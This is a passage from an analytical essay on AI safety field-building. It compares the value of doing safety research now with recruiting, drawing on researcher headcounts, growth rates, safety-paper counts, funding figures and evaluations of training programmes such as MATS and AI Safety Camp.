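One reason to expect plenty of outside help is that people tend to act when a danger becomes obvious. In 2020 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised interviews with four researchers, including himself, who were fairly optimistic about AI risk. They broadly expected mainstream machine-learning researchers to try to fix problems as evidence of them grew. Shah estimated about a 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe even without extra work by people concerned about the long-term future. Adam Gleave, another of the four, thought most AI researchers ignored these problems only because it seemed too early to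 work on them.

The economist Robin Hanson drew the strongest practical conclusion, that perhaps a hundred people should be paying attention to AI safety and the rest of the effort should wait until there was a concrete design to study. He also worried that thousands of enthusiasts would predict disaster too early and teach the public to ignore later warnings. In his view, recruiting early could reduce the help available when it is needed.

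The others did not think early work was pointless. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI systems on human feedback, estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort could halve the loss. Shah's optimism also depended heavily on AI improving gradually, so that problems would show up in time to fix them. He put the chance of doom at 70% if progress came in a sudden jump, though he was very unsure of that figure.

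A reader of Shah's newsletter objected that machine-learning researchers often try random fixes until something seems to work, and might respond to each warning with a patch that fails on more powerful systems. Shah had already named this as a likely crux in the newsletter. He expected researchers to solve the problems rather than patch them, and didn't know why other people's intuitions differed.

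Christiano made a related argument in a 2023 reply to the Conjecture post, though he was discussing whether faster AI progress does harm rather than whether to recruit. He expected investment in safety to increase greatly as the risks became more immediate, and he thought research would also become much more useful. He estimated that most of the safety community's work was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to a catastrophe, although the difference was smaller on average.

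These two claims, about the amount of later work and its usefulness, affect the engineer's choice differently from ordinary exogenous growth. Growth of 21% a year depends only on time, so there will be too few researchers if the deadline comes early. An increase in effort in response to the danger would come before the deadline, whether early or late.

Suppose the field of 600 with 21% exogenous growth also gets 10,000 researcher-years of outside work in the last two years before AI arrives, whenever that is. Because this help now comes before the early deadline as well as the late one, an extra year of research today loses more than three-quarters of its value, and the break-even rate falls from 0.39 to 0.25. Outside help therefore favours research now if it arrives in time for only the late deadline, but recruiting if it arrives in time for both.

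If the reader who feared temporary patches is right, much of this work wouldn't count. If only a tenth of the work addressed problems that persist in more powerful systems, the break-even rate would be 0.37, almost the same as without any late increase.

The usefulness of late work has a larger effect. Without the extra 10,000 researcher-years, if research in the last two years before the deadline counts ten times as much as earlier research, the break-even rate drops from 0.39 to about 0.05, or one recruit for every twenty years of recruiting. The rate drops because a recruit who starts after one year works during those two years in either case, while the engineer's research this year never falls within them. Christiano's guess about relevance therefore matters more here than any of the growth rates in the table.

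It is only a guess, though, and it applies less well the sooner advanced AI arrives. If that happens in two years, this year's research already falls in the most useful period, and a recruit who needs a year of training will miss half of it. The break-even rate is then one recruit per year of field-building. A late rush of researchers would also need people who knew which problems were worth working on, and some of those people would have to start before the danger was obvious.

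## How fast the field has grown since 2015

The calculations so far have used a field of 600 researchers growing by 21% a year. Both figures come from Stephen McAleese. He estimated in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) that the field had about 300 full-time equivalents in technical research and 100 in other work, such as policy and advocacy. His *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* raised those estimates to about 600 in technical research and 500 in other work. Nobody seems to have produced a better count, but 21% is probably too low for the decade since 2015.

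| | 2022 | 2025 | Yearly growth between the surveys | Rate McAleese gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% | 21% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% | about 30% |
| Both | 400 | 1,100 | 40% | none |

The last two columns differ because McAleese calculated his rates from the 2025 data alone rather than from both surveys. He estimated the field's size in earlier years from the year each organisation started, then fitted curves to those estimates.

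### How McAleese counted

He found organisations through web searches and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. He then looked at each organisation's website, publications and staff LinkedIn profiles, and made an intuitive guess at how many people worked on safety full-time. The technical list has 70 organisations, three of which have closed. He estimates that the other 67 have a total of 604 full-time-equivalent staff working on safety.

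He counted the organisations and their staff for each year from 2010 to 2025. An exponential curve fitted the data on technical organisations best, with growth of 24% a year in the number of organisations and 21% in staff. Staff numbers grew more slowly because the newer organisations are smaller.

McAleese's 2022 survey forecast 484 technical FTEs for 2025, 20% below the 604 he later counted. The forecast's growth rate, which he has described as 28% a year, was reasonable. But at that rate, reaching 484 in 2025 means starting from only about 230 in 2022, when he had just counted 300. Applied to 300, the same rate would have given 629, only 4% too high. Some of that accuracy would have been luck, because the second survey also found organisations that the first had missed.

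### The early years

In the 2025 survey, McAleese counted each organisation at its present size for every year since it started. Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in his table, so it counts as 30 people even in 2010, the year the company began. This gives a total of 56 people for 2015, more than half of them at DeepMind. A reader who was around at the time guessed that at most 30 people were doing research on existential risk from AI in 2015, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

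Overestimating the early totals makes growth look slower than it was. An exponential curve fitted to the table's totals from 2010 to 2025 reproduces the 21% annual growth rate. Fitting only the totals from 2015 onwards gives 27%, because this leaves out five years in which the count barely changed. If the field had 30 people in 2015, it has grown by 35% a year since.

In 2022, McAleese had instead assumed that each organisation started with one person and added staff at a steady pace until it reached its present size. Applied to the 2025 table, that rule gives about 25 people in 2015, close to the reader's guess, but only about 160 in 2022, roughly half the number he counted that year. The 2022 figure is too low because some organisations start with far more than one person, whereas the rule gives Anthropic, which has 40 safety researchers in the table, only one in 2021.

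| How the earlier totals are estimated | 2015 | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year, 2015–2025 | Growth per year, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present size from the start | 56 | 386 | 604 | 27% | 16% |
| Steady growth from one person | 25 | 158 | 604 | 37% | 56% |
| Reader's guess for 2015, survey for 2022 | 30 | 300 | 604 | 35% | 26% |

Growth since 2015 is at least 27% a year in every row. The rows differ much more for the last three years. Growth rises from 30% a year before 2022 to 56% afterwards in the middle row, but falls from 39% to 26% in the bottom row.

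The bottom row seems the most believable because it doesn't require a guess about how each organisation grew. But the reader had a narrow kind of research in mind, while the 2025 table includes companies that protect AI products from attack. Under the broader definition, there would have been more than 30 people in 2015, and growth since then would be somewhat below 35%.

### Whether growth levelled off in 2025

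Another reader thought the curves seemed to flatten in 2025, which might mean the field was approaching a plateau. McAleese replied that it was only September, so the data left out organisations that would start later in the year.

The table leaves out the last three months of 2025, but this explains only part of the slowdown. Organisations that started in 2025 account for 24 people in the table, compared with 83 for 2024 and 136 for 2023. If new organisations kept appearing at the same pace for the rest of the year, the 2025 figure would reach only about 32.

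The counting rule probably explains much of the rest. Every organisation is counted at its present size from the year it started, so later hiring never appears as growth in the year it happened. The evaluation group METR started in 2023 and has 31 people in the table, and all of them count as growth in 2023 even if half of them joined in 2025. The newest organisations have had little time to hire, so the last year or two will always look slow under this rule. The same count repeated in 2028 might show faster growth for 2025.

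If the field were levelling off near 600 people, there would be much less reason to recruit. McAleese's data don't rule out such a levelling off, but the number of safety papers kept rising in 2026.

### People the surveys leave out

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that McAleese had counted only people who work at AI safety organisations. Many academics study safety without belonging to one or calling their work AI safety. The researcher also put the center's technical staff at about 18 full-time equivalents, where McAleese had 10. McAleese accepted the general point and gave the example of someone who isn't in his count because they split their time between testing language models on ordinary benchmarks and developing alignment methods.

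An undercount doesn't affect the growth rate if each survey misses the same share of the field, but that share may have changed. One reader noticed that McAleese's figure for 2016 rose from under 50 in the first survey to over 100 in the second. Part of the increase came from the change of rule, but the reader suspected that each new survey also adds people who had already been working on safety for years. If so, the true number today could be 50% to 100% higher than the count, or about 900 to 1,200. If the 2022 survey missed a larger share of the field than the 2025 survey did, growth between them was slower than 26%.

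Chinese researchers are the clearest omission. The technical table includes only one group at a Chinese university, whose 10 people make up under 2% of the total. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks research, reports on its *AI safety* page that 12% of the world's English-language safety articles from 2019 to 2024 had at least one author from a Chinese organisation, compared with 21% for American organisations. China's yearly output rose by 365% over the period, or about 36% a year, while America's rose by 66%, or 11% a year. Including Chinese groups would therefore probably raise the field's growth rate as well as its size.

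The Observatory uses a very broad definition of safety. Its shares imply about 56,000 safety articles in six years, around a hundred times as many as in a stricter count of papers at the three largest machine-learning conferences. Many of the 56,000 may have little to do with advanced AI.

The count of company staff is also doubtful. McAleese lists 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, or 85 in total. He based these numbers on the companies' research agendas and publications. One reader was surprised that the figures for Anthropic and DeepMind were so low, and another thought DeepMind's team had at least 40 people.

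The only headcount for 2026 covers four companies, including OpenAI and xAI. It comes from Olson's March column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026). According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. About 200 of the safety staff work at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

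Mentat notes that the column doesn't define a safety role, and the 373 may include staff who moderate content or write policy. The difference between that count and McAleese's 85 therefore doesn't show that company safety teams more than quadrupled in six months. If all 373 did technical safety research, using that figure in place of McAleese's 85 would raise his total from 604 to about 890.

### Policy and advocacy staff

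The non-technical figures are less reliable. McAleese found that a straight line fitted them well, and described the growth as about 30% a year. But a straight line adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage growth falls over time. A line fitted to his published table adds about 33 people a year, which is 67% of the 49 people in the field in 2015 but 7% of the 489 in 2025.

The 30% growth rate matches the average compound rate from 2010 to 2025. For 2010, the table lists only DeepMind's 10 policy staff. From 2015 to 2025, the average is 26%. Forecasts depend on whether growth is assumed to be exponential or linear. Starting from 500 people in 2025, growth of 30% a year gives almost 1,900 in 2030, whereas linear growth gives about 670.

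The growth of 71% a year between the surveys is mostly a result of counting differently. For example, the discussion of the 2022 survey included an estimate of five people for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that studies the effects of AI, because many of its 21 research fellows also worked elsewhere. The 2025 table lists 25 people. A member of the Centre then commented that perhaps a quarter of them, or about six, worked on the governance of advanced AI. The Centre therefore appears to have grown fivefold, although it may have gained only one relevant person.

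Some of the growth was real, since organisations that started in 2023 or later have 195 people in the table, 50 of them at the European AI Office, which enforces part of the EU's AI law. Adding those 195 to the 100 people counted in 2022 gives growth of 43% a year, even if no older organisation hired anyone. But if the older organisations already had their present staff in 2022, the non-technical field had 294 people then and has grown by only 18% a year.

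McAleese also found that the number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025. Researchers choose which interests to list, though, and some were probably doing similar work before they added this one.

### Safety papers

Counting research papers avoids having to guess staff numbers from websites. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to identify safety papers from the titles and abstracts of every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Its 2026 figures don't include NeurIPS.

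| Year | Safety papers | Safety share | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers grew by 96% a year from 2020 to 2025. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how AI research treats racial harm, includes a second count with a similar result. It covered ten conferences and found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, or growth of 107% a year. The two counts aren't fully independent, since both include the three conferences above and both used language models to classify abstracts. But Silva also included conferences on language processing and AI ethics, and wrote a separate definition of safety.

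The number of papers has grown several times faster than the number of staff. The three conferences had 48 safety papers in 2022, when the field had about 300 technical FTEs, and 744 in 2025, when it had about 600. Papers per person rose nearly eightfold, and researchers' productivity surely didn't rise that much in three years.

Most of the extra papers came from people McAleese doesn't count. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available full text had one. The number of papers with such a link grew by about 63% a year, though from only five, while the rest grew by more than 100% a year.

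Some of the increase may also come from changes in wording or in where people publish. A classifier that uses abstracts will count a paper on tricking image-recognition systems as safety research if it mentions the dangers of advanced AI, and authors now have more reason to mention them. Safety researchers who used to post their work on internet forums may be sending more of it to conferences. The conference data leave out forum posts, preprints and workshop papers, which make up much of the field's work.

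Paper counts are therefore a poor guide to the number of full-time safety researchers. They are better evidence of how crowded the field is, because a useful result from a part-time academic reduces the remaining work just as much as one from a full-time specialist. If these papers are relevant to advanced AI, total research effort is probably growing faster than the headcount suggests.

### Funding

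Funding is harder to measure. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer reported that Open Philanthropy gave $243.5 million to reduce risks from AI between August 2015 and October 2022. They roughly divided this into $132 million for research and $111 million for influence over AI developers. Assuming Open Philanthropy supplied two-thirds of all this funding, they estimated total past spending at $198 million on research and $167 million on influence. Elsewhere in the post, they put Open Philanthropy's AI spending at $157 million, so even one funder's total depends on which grants are counted.

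They guessed that research spending had grown by 25% a year since 2005 and influence spending by 40% a year since 2015. If the guess for influence is right, spending on it was between $50 million and $60 million in 2022. Bergal's team alone gave more than $150 million in 2025, which would fit continued growth of about 40% a year. The comparison is loose, because her team pays for field-building, while the influence category also includes attempts to sway AI companies directly.

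The money available for future grants has been much less steady. Cook and Corlouer cited an estimate that effective altruism's funds grew by 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, reaching $46 billion. They put the total at $32.3 billion in October 2022. Within weeks, the loss of Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune cut it to $15.3 billion, a third of the 2021 figure.

### Growth in AI research as a whole

AI research has also expanded quickly. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), the number of papers at five leading AI conferences rose from 1,206 in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024, or about 26% a year. One of the five didn't take place in 2014, so the true rate is slightly lower. The number of technical safety researchers grew by 27% to 37% a year over nearly the same decade, so safety research at least kept pace.

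Whether AI safety has grown faster than AI research as a whole since 2022 depends on the measure. The total number of papers accepted at the three conferences in the table grew by 35% a year from 2022 to 2025, faster than the 26% growth in safety staff between McAleese's surveys. But the number of safety papers at the same conferences grew by about 150% a year.

The companies that build the most advanced systems have grown faster still. One of McAleese's readers cited figures showing that OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 (78% a year if that took four years) and that Anthropic and DeepMind more than tripled. The reader estimated that research on AI capabilities, which makes AI systems more powerful, was growing 30% to 40% a year, and thought safety was growing a bit more slowly.

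Total employment exaggerates the growth in research staff, because these companies are hiring many more salespeople. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that over a year, sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Safety may also be a falling share of what the companies publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found a downward trend at Anthropic, though it counted a short blog post the same as a major paper. Safety's share could also fall while the safety team grows, if the company's other research grows faster.

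A faster-growing capabilities field strengthens the case for doing safety research now if it makes advanced AI arrive sooner. It may also raise the cost of influencing AI developers. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a given amount of money bought only 60% as much influence over them in 2022 as in 2015, partly because more organisations might build AGI.

### Assumed and observed rates

The table compares assumed growth rates with the nearest observations. Some observations are a poor match because nobody has measured spending on research or influence directly.

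| Who assumed it, and for what | Assumed growth per year | Nearest observation | What a correction would favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, members of a movement before its plateau | 10% or more | 27–37%, technical staff, 2015–2025 | Recruiting, if members cause the growth |
| Cotton-Barratt, safety work (implied) | about 6% | 27–37%, technical staff, 2015–2025 | Research for early AI, unless the field soon levels off |
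| Cook and Corlouer, research spending | 25% | 16–26%, technical staff, 2022–2025 | Little change |
| Cook and Corlouer, influence spending | 40% | 18–71%, non-technical staff, 2022–2025 | Little change |
| Cook and Corlouer, capital | 20% at first | about 6%, 2015–2022, without Bankman-Fried | Slower spending in their main model |
| Cook and Corlouer, people, skills and trust | 40% at first | 17–40%, all staff, 2022–2025 | More direct work now |

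Cotton-Barratt never stated a growth rate, but we can work one out from his colleagues' median estimate that late AI would receive ten times as much total work as early AI. Suppose early AI arrives 15 years after 2015 and late AI 45 years after. If the field grows steadily, by a factor of x every 15 years, the ratio of the two totals is (x³ − 1)/(x − 1), or x² + x + 1. Setting this equal to 10 gives x = 2.54, or growth of 6.4% a year. Other dates within his two periods give different rates, such as about 4% for arrival after 10 and 45 years, and about 10% for arrival after 10 and 30 years.

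The field has grown much faster than 6% a year, but the ratio also depends on when growth stops, so the faster growth alone doesn't show that a ratio of ten is far too low. The next table uses the growth from 30 people in 2015 to 604 in 2025, followed by assumed growth of 21% a year until the field levels off. The last column shows the result of putting the new ratio into his direct-value model, in which present work doesn't affect later work, while keeping his other median estimates.

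| Size at which the field levels off | Total work by 2060 as a multiple of the total by 2030 | Value of work on early AI relative to late AI |
|---|---|---|
| 604 (no further growth) | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| 2,000 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 36 | 12 |
| Never | 360 | 120 |

A plateau at 2,000 researchers gives almost exactly the original ratio of ten, so his colleagues could be right about the total even if they were badly wrong about the first decade. Anyone claiming that early AI deserves much more priority than he gave it would need to argue that the field will grow well beyond 2,000 people. The bottom row is only for comparison, since it requires almost half a million safety researchers by 2060.

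For Cook and Corlouer, the gap in capital matters most. As shown earlier, slower growth lowers the best spending rate in their main model but raises it in a version without the S-shaped success curve, so a funder can't tell from the growth rate alone whether to speed up or slow down. The two spending rates matter much less because they are used only to estimate how much research and influence already existed in 2022, and rough figures are enough for that, according to the post.

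Their alternate model, in which a funder builds up people, skills and trust before using them, is more sensitive to the growth rate. It uses initial growth of 40% a year, which matches the growth in the combined total from the two surveys. But much of that growth came from the change in how McAleese counted policy staff. If the true rate is closer to 20% or 25%, the funder gains less by waiting and should start direct work sooner.

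The field grew at double-digit rates for a decade, so Ord's assumption was correct for that period. The headcounts are too rough to show whether the field has begun to level off, as he expected it eventually would.

The uncertainty about the growth rate has little effect on the engineer's choice between research and recruiting. In the earlier example, where advanced AI is equally likely to arrive in 3 years or in 15, the break-even rate under exogenous growth is 0.36 recruits per year of recruiting if the field grows 16% a year, 0.46 if it grows 35%, and 0.50 if it doubles every year, as conference papers have. If growth is endogenous and comes from recruiters, the corresponding rates are 0.19, 0.16 and 0.11. The size of the field doesn't affect these numbers, so the missing academics and Chinese groups matter to her choice only if they are growing at a different rate from everyone else.

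## How much of the growth was caused by recruitment and training

By McAleese's counts, AI safety had about 700 more people in 2025 than in 2022. To say how much recruitment and training contributed to that increase, we would need to know how many of the newcomers would have joined anyway, and how much later.

Recruiting people earlier matters even if they would all have joined eventually. Suppose the only effect of the training programmes from 2022 onwards was to bring people in a year early. The number of technical researchers doubled from 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025. Without the programmes, the field would have been a year behind, with about 476 researchers in 2025, so the programmes would account for about 124 of the 300 extra researchers. But they would have raised the growth rate only temporarily, because once everyone arrives a year early, the field stays a year ahead and grows at its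 old rate.

It also matters whether somebody equally good would have taken the same job. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, counts a placement as growth only if the person would not have got the job otherwise and the employer could not have found an equally good candidate. An organisation with money for one researcher hires one, however much training its applicants have had. If the runner-up was just as good, the training changed who got the job but didn't make the field larger.

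### The 2023 career survey

In 2023 Coefficient Giving's field-building team surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. In an open-ended question, the team asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. Respondents named university groups most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%). The writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of work on AI risk, was named by 11%.

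These numbers are large, and it would be surprising if the programmes had no effect. But Bergal's team chose its respondents ad hoc, finding some of them through organisations that do field-building. The respondents also knew that a funder was asking, which may have brought its grantees to mind. Bergal acknowledges both problems and says her team tries to correct for them when using the data.

The survey is also old, and mostly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, when people often came to AI safety through effective altruism. Bergal thinks people now more often encounter AI safety directly. Only six respondents named MATS, which has since had more than 600 alumni.

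A larger problem is that the survey had no comparison group. It covered people who had entered the field or were likely to, so it can't show how many students attended the same groups but chose other careers. It also can't show how many of the 329 would have found another way into the field, even if they accurately identified the most important influences on their careers.

Personal accounts that Bergal collected separately show how much the effect of a university group can vary. Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood Research, thinks Harvard's student safety group was probably necessary for him to consider the work seriously. Catherine Brewer, who makes grants at Coefficient Giving, guesses that the people she met at Oxford made her take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. Both could truthfully have listed a university group among their top influences, even though Kaufman might not have entered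 the field without one and Brewer mainly describes a speed-up.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, had expected to go into finance. He credits his move into AI safety to a work of fan fiction, a summer camp, the Cambridge effective altruism group, a call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships. If he would have gone into finance had any one of these been missing, then each of them caused his whole career in safety. Several programmes can therefore each correctly claim credit for the same researcher, but adding up their claims would count him several times.

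### What happened to people who took the courses

Following everyone who took a course avoids one of the survey's problems, because the data still include people who left the field. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, examined 17 training programmes in 2026. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey they based their claims on.

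MATS reported in August 2026 that 75% of the alumni who graduated before 2026 were working in AI safety or security. In 2024, it surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts. Of the 72 who replied (a 46% response rate), 78% were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently. The share among all alumni of those cohorts could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were doing such research, to 90%, if all of them were.

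Neither figure measures how many people would have entered the field without MATS. In the 2024 survey, 78% said that their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened otherwise, but the published figure combines those two answers, and people who would not have published without MATS might still have entered the field. Ten per cent said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

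Thomas-Walters found it more revealing that 30% of the alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. She suspects that people this motivated would have entered the field anyway. That seems reasonable, though some of them may have wanted the mentor so much because they saw no other way in.

Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, replied that its main aim is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, and that it deliberately picks the strongest applicants. He added that Coefficient Giving had made several detailed studies of MATS but published none of them. In a job advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), MATS acknowledged that its understanding of its own impact is "more qualitative than it should be". The analyst it hires will have to estimate what one more fellow or mentor adds.

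BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety, says that it has more than 10,000 alumni and that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. A quarter of 10,000 is 2,500, more than twice the number of people McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. Either BlueDot defines an impactful role broadly or the 25% doesn't apply to all its alumni.

An older analysis of the 2022 alignment course that became part of BlueDot is more informative. The organisers accepted 342 people, 18 of whom were already working on AI safety. By early 2024 they could find 123 working on it more or less full-time, an increase of 105. Of those 105, 20 had shown no interest in such a career when they applied, and the organisers thought most of them would not have been in the field without the course. The other 85 had already wanted to work on safety, and the organisers claimed only to have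 helped them get there sooner or do better work.

The course's own organisers judged that about a fifth of the new people would not have joined the field without it. That could be too high, since ChatGPT came out later in 2022 and may have persuaded some of the 20 to join anyway. It could also be too low, because many people who want to change career never do.

AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small research teams for a few weeks, is the only programme in the audit to have commissioned and published a full outside assessment. Holton and Yagudin, of the research firm Arb, looked up 101 participants from three of its camps. Twenty-one had first published on AI or AI safety after attending, not counting work from the camp itself. Holton and Yagudin then excluded people with earlier research experience in AI or a related subject, which left eight who had plausibly changed direction because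 of the camp.

The evaluators also surveyed participants from every camp. Of the 24 who replied, four called the camp pivotal and eight called it a nudge in a direction they were already taking. If those four were the only ones of the 249 participants to change course, the conversion rate was 1.6%. Overall, Holton estimated with 70% confidence that the rate was 5% to 10%. He had expected almost no real career changes and was surprised by how many he found. Arb's directors had attended the camp, but Holton investigated independently.

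The step from 21 people to eight is the weakest part of the study. It assumes that someone with research experience would have moved into safety anyway, although an established researcher with a good job may need more persuading than a student. Still, the study is more thorough than anything the larger programmes have published.

### What a new researcher costs

Holton and Yagudin estimated that the camp spends roughly $12,000 to $30,000 for each researcher who would not otherwise have joined. Funding an existing independent researcher for a year costs about $80,000, which would produce about three to seven new researchers if spent on the camp instead. In the earlier example with deadlines in 3 or 15 years, the break-even recruitment rate was never above 0.55 recruits per year of recruiting.

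Even on the least favourable figures, the camp does slightly better than break even. If it spends $300,000 on 100 participants and 1.6% of them become researchers, each new researcher costs about $188,000, so $80,000 pays for 0.43 of a new researcher. The break-even rate is 0.39 if the field grows 21% a year and present effort causes none of that growth.

The comparison leaves out the weeks that participants and mentors give to the camp, which the mentors could have spent on research. Kidd says that MATS's mentors are volunteers too, and that good ones seem much rarer than good fellows. The break-even calculation also assumes that a recruit is as able as the engineer who gave up her research to find him, but Holton and Yagudin could not judge the quality of the new researchers' work.

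The value of training a recruit also depends on who pays for their research afterwards. If a government or company pays, the funder who paid for the training gets the later research at no extra cost. If the same funder pays, the recruit competes with existing researchers for grants, and the gain is only the difference in value between the recruit's project and the best project the funder would otherwise have supported. Partly for this reason, Holton and Yagudin concluded that training a new researcher is only slightly better than funding a typical safety project.

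### The Center for AI Safety's models

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, commissioned models intended to count all the research a programme adds. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) defines their unit, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), as a full-time year of work done now by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. A year of work counts for more or less than one QARY depending on its quality, timing and relevance.

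| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at the NeurIPS conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Research competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Stipends for undergraduate research | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
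| Atlas Fellowship for school pupils | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Baseline: one scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Baseline: one PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

On these figures, all three programmes for professional researchers do better than funding a scientist directly, while some student programmes do better and others do worse. The social looks about 170 times as good as funding the scientist, a ratio large enough to be suspicious.

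Most of the spread comes from differences in cost per person. The social costs about $15 per participant, the workshop $200 and the competition $300, so for the same money the social reaches 20 times as many people as the competition. The social is 19 times as cost-effective even before the model accounts for who those people are.

The next guess in the model is that one professor equals ten research scientists and one engineer or PhD student equals a tenth of a scientist. This widens the gap to about 110 times, because many professors go to the social and many engineers enter the competition. A reader who valued a good engineer as highly as a scientist would get a very different ranking.

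The model also includes a guess about how much people change their research afterwards. For the competition, which involved finding hidden malicious behaviour in AI models, it assumes that scientists, professors and PhD students move 2% of their later research towards that subject. For people who attend the social, it assumes a smaller shift towards the topics the Center favours. The whole value of the social depends on this shift. The social would do worse than the scientist only if the assumed figure were more than 170 times too high, but it could easily be that wrong, because nobody can intuitively tell a 1% change in a stranger's research plans from a 0.01% change.

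The models' developers call their assumptions "first-pass guesses" and say that most came from a moment's thought. They meant the models to support decisions rather than settle them. For the baseline, they generously assumed that the scientist is ten times as able as the average researcher. If the scientist had average ability, the baseline would fall from 170 to 17.

The models also discount research by 20% for each year it is delayed, on the grounds that new areas grow quickly and an early contribution counts for more in a field of three people than in one of 300. At this rate, one year of research now is worth about six years of research done eight years from now, roughly when a current undergraduate would finish a PhD. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, because better AI systems would be available to study, a year of research now would be worth less than three months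 of that later research. The estimated value of training undergraduates differs by a factor of about 26 between these two assumptions.

One of the camp's evaluators later converted Arb's estimate into the same units. He began with 333 QARYs per $1 million, then cut this to about 75 after a reader pointed out the 20% discount and the low weight on engineers. A three-year delay before the recruits start work would halve that figure. The camp then falls between the summer course and the student group, and well below the scientist. So the camp looks several times better than direct research in Arb's calculation but several times worse in the Center's, mainly because the Center's baseline scientist is ten times as able as average and works on a topic ten times as relevant.

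The models also suggest a kind of growth that a staff count would miss. A professor who moves 2% of her work towards safety wouldn't appear in McAleese's figures, but some of her papers might be about safety. Conference events may be one reason so many safety papers now come from people outside known safety organisations, though other developments in AI after 2022 may also have contributed.

### ChatGPT, governments and companies

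OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within a year newspapers and heads of government were discussing AI risk. If the release caused most of the field's growth, organisations founded afterwards should have many more people than those founded just before. The staff figures in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* allow a rough check of this.

| When the organisation started | Technical staff in 2025 | Non-technical staff in 2025 |
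|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | 247 | 82 |
| 2023–2025 | 243 | 195 |
| 2023–2025, without UK, EU and US government bodies | 192 | 110 |

Technical organisations founded from 2020 to 2022 have slightly more staff than those founded from 2023 to 2025, so ChatGPT, released in late 2022, doesn't seem to have created the field. However, the older organisations have had longer to hire, and some of their growth must have come after 2022. For example, Anthropic was founded in 2021, but most of the 40 safety researchers listed for it in the table may have joined since ChatGPT's release.

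Policy and advocacy grew much more, and governments account for most of that growth. In McAleese's tables, the UK's AI Security Institute has 50 technical and 25 other staff, the European AI Office has 50, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has 10, and the British research funder ARIA has one. All four started in 2023 or 2024, according to the tables, so all 136 people count as growth since 2022 and make up 19% of the 700 extra people. Including two Chinese bodies would raise the figure to 151, or 22%.

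The field's recruiters did not create these jobs. If the training programmes had never existed, the British government would probably still have filled its 75 posts, perhaps with people who knew less about AI safety. The programmes may therefore deserve some credit for the quality of the institute's staff but not much for their number. But people already in the field had spent years telling governments that advanced AI was dangerous, and without them the government might not have created the institute.

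It is harder to tell when companies hired their safety researchers. The table lists a total of 90 technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Not all of them arrived since 2022, but if they had, they would account for 30% of the growth in technical staff. The table may undercount company researchers, though, so the true share could be higher than 30%.

Holton and Yagudin call jobs like these a "pull", because the pay attracts people, and training programmes a "push". Base salaries at private organisations run from about $200,000 to $300,000, and a researcher's total pay at OpenAI or Anthropic can reach $1 million including shares. Such pay is a strong reason to learn about AI safety whether or not courses exist. The two work together, since a course is more attractive when it leads to a job, and employers can hire faster when courses have already trained the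 applicants.

### The attention of 2026

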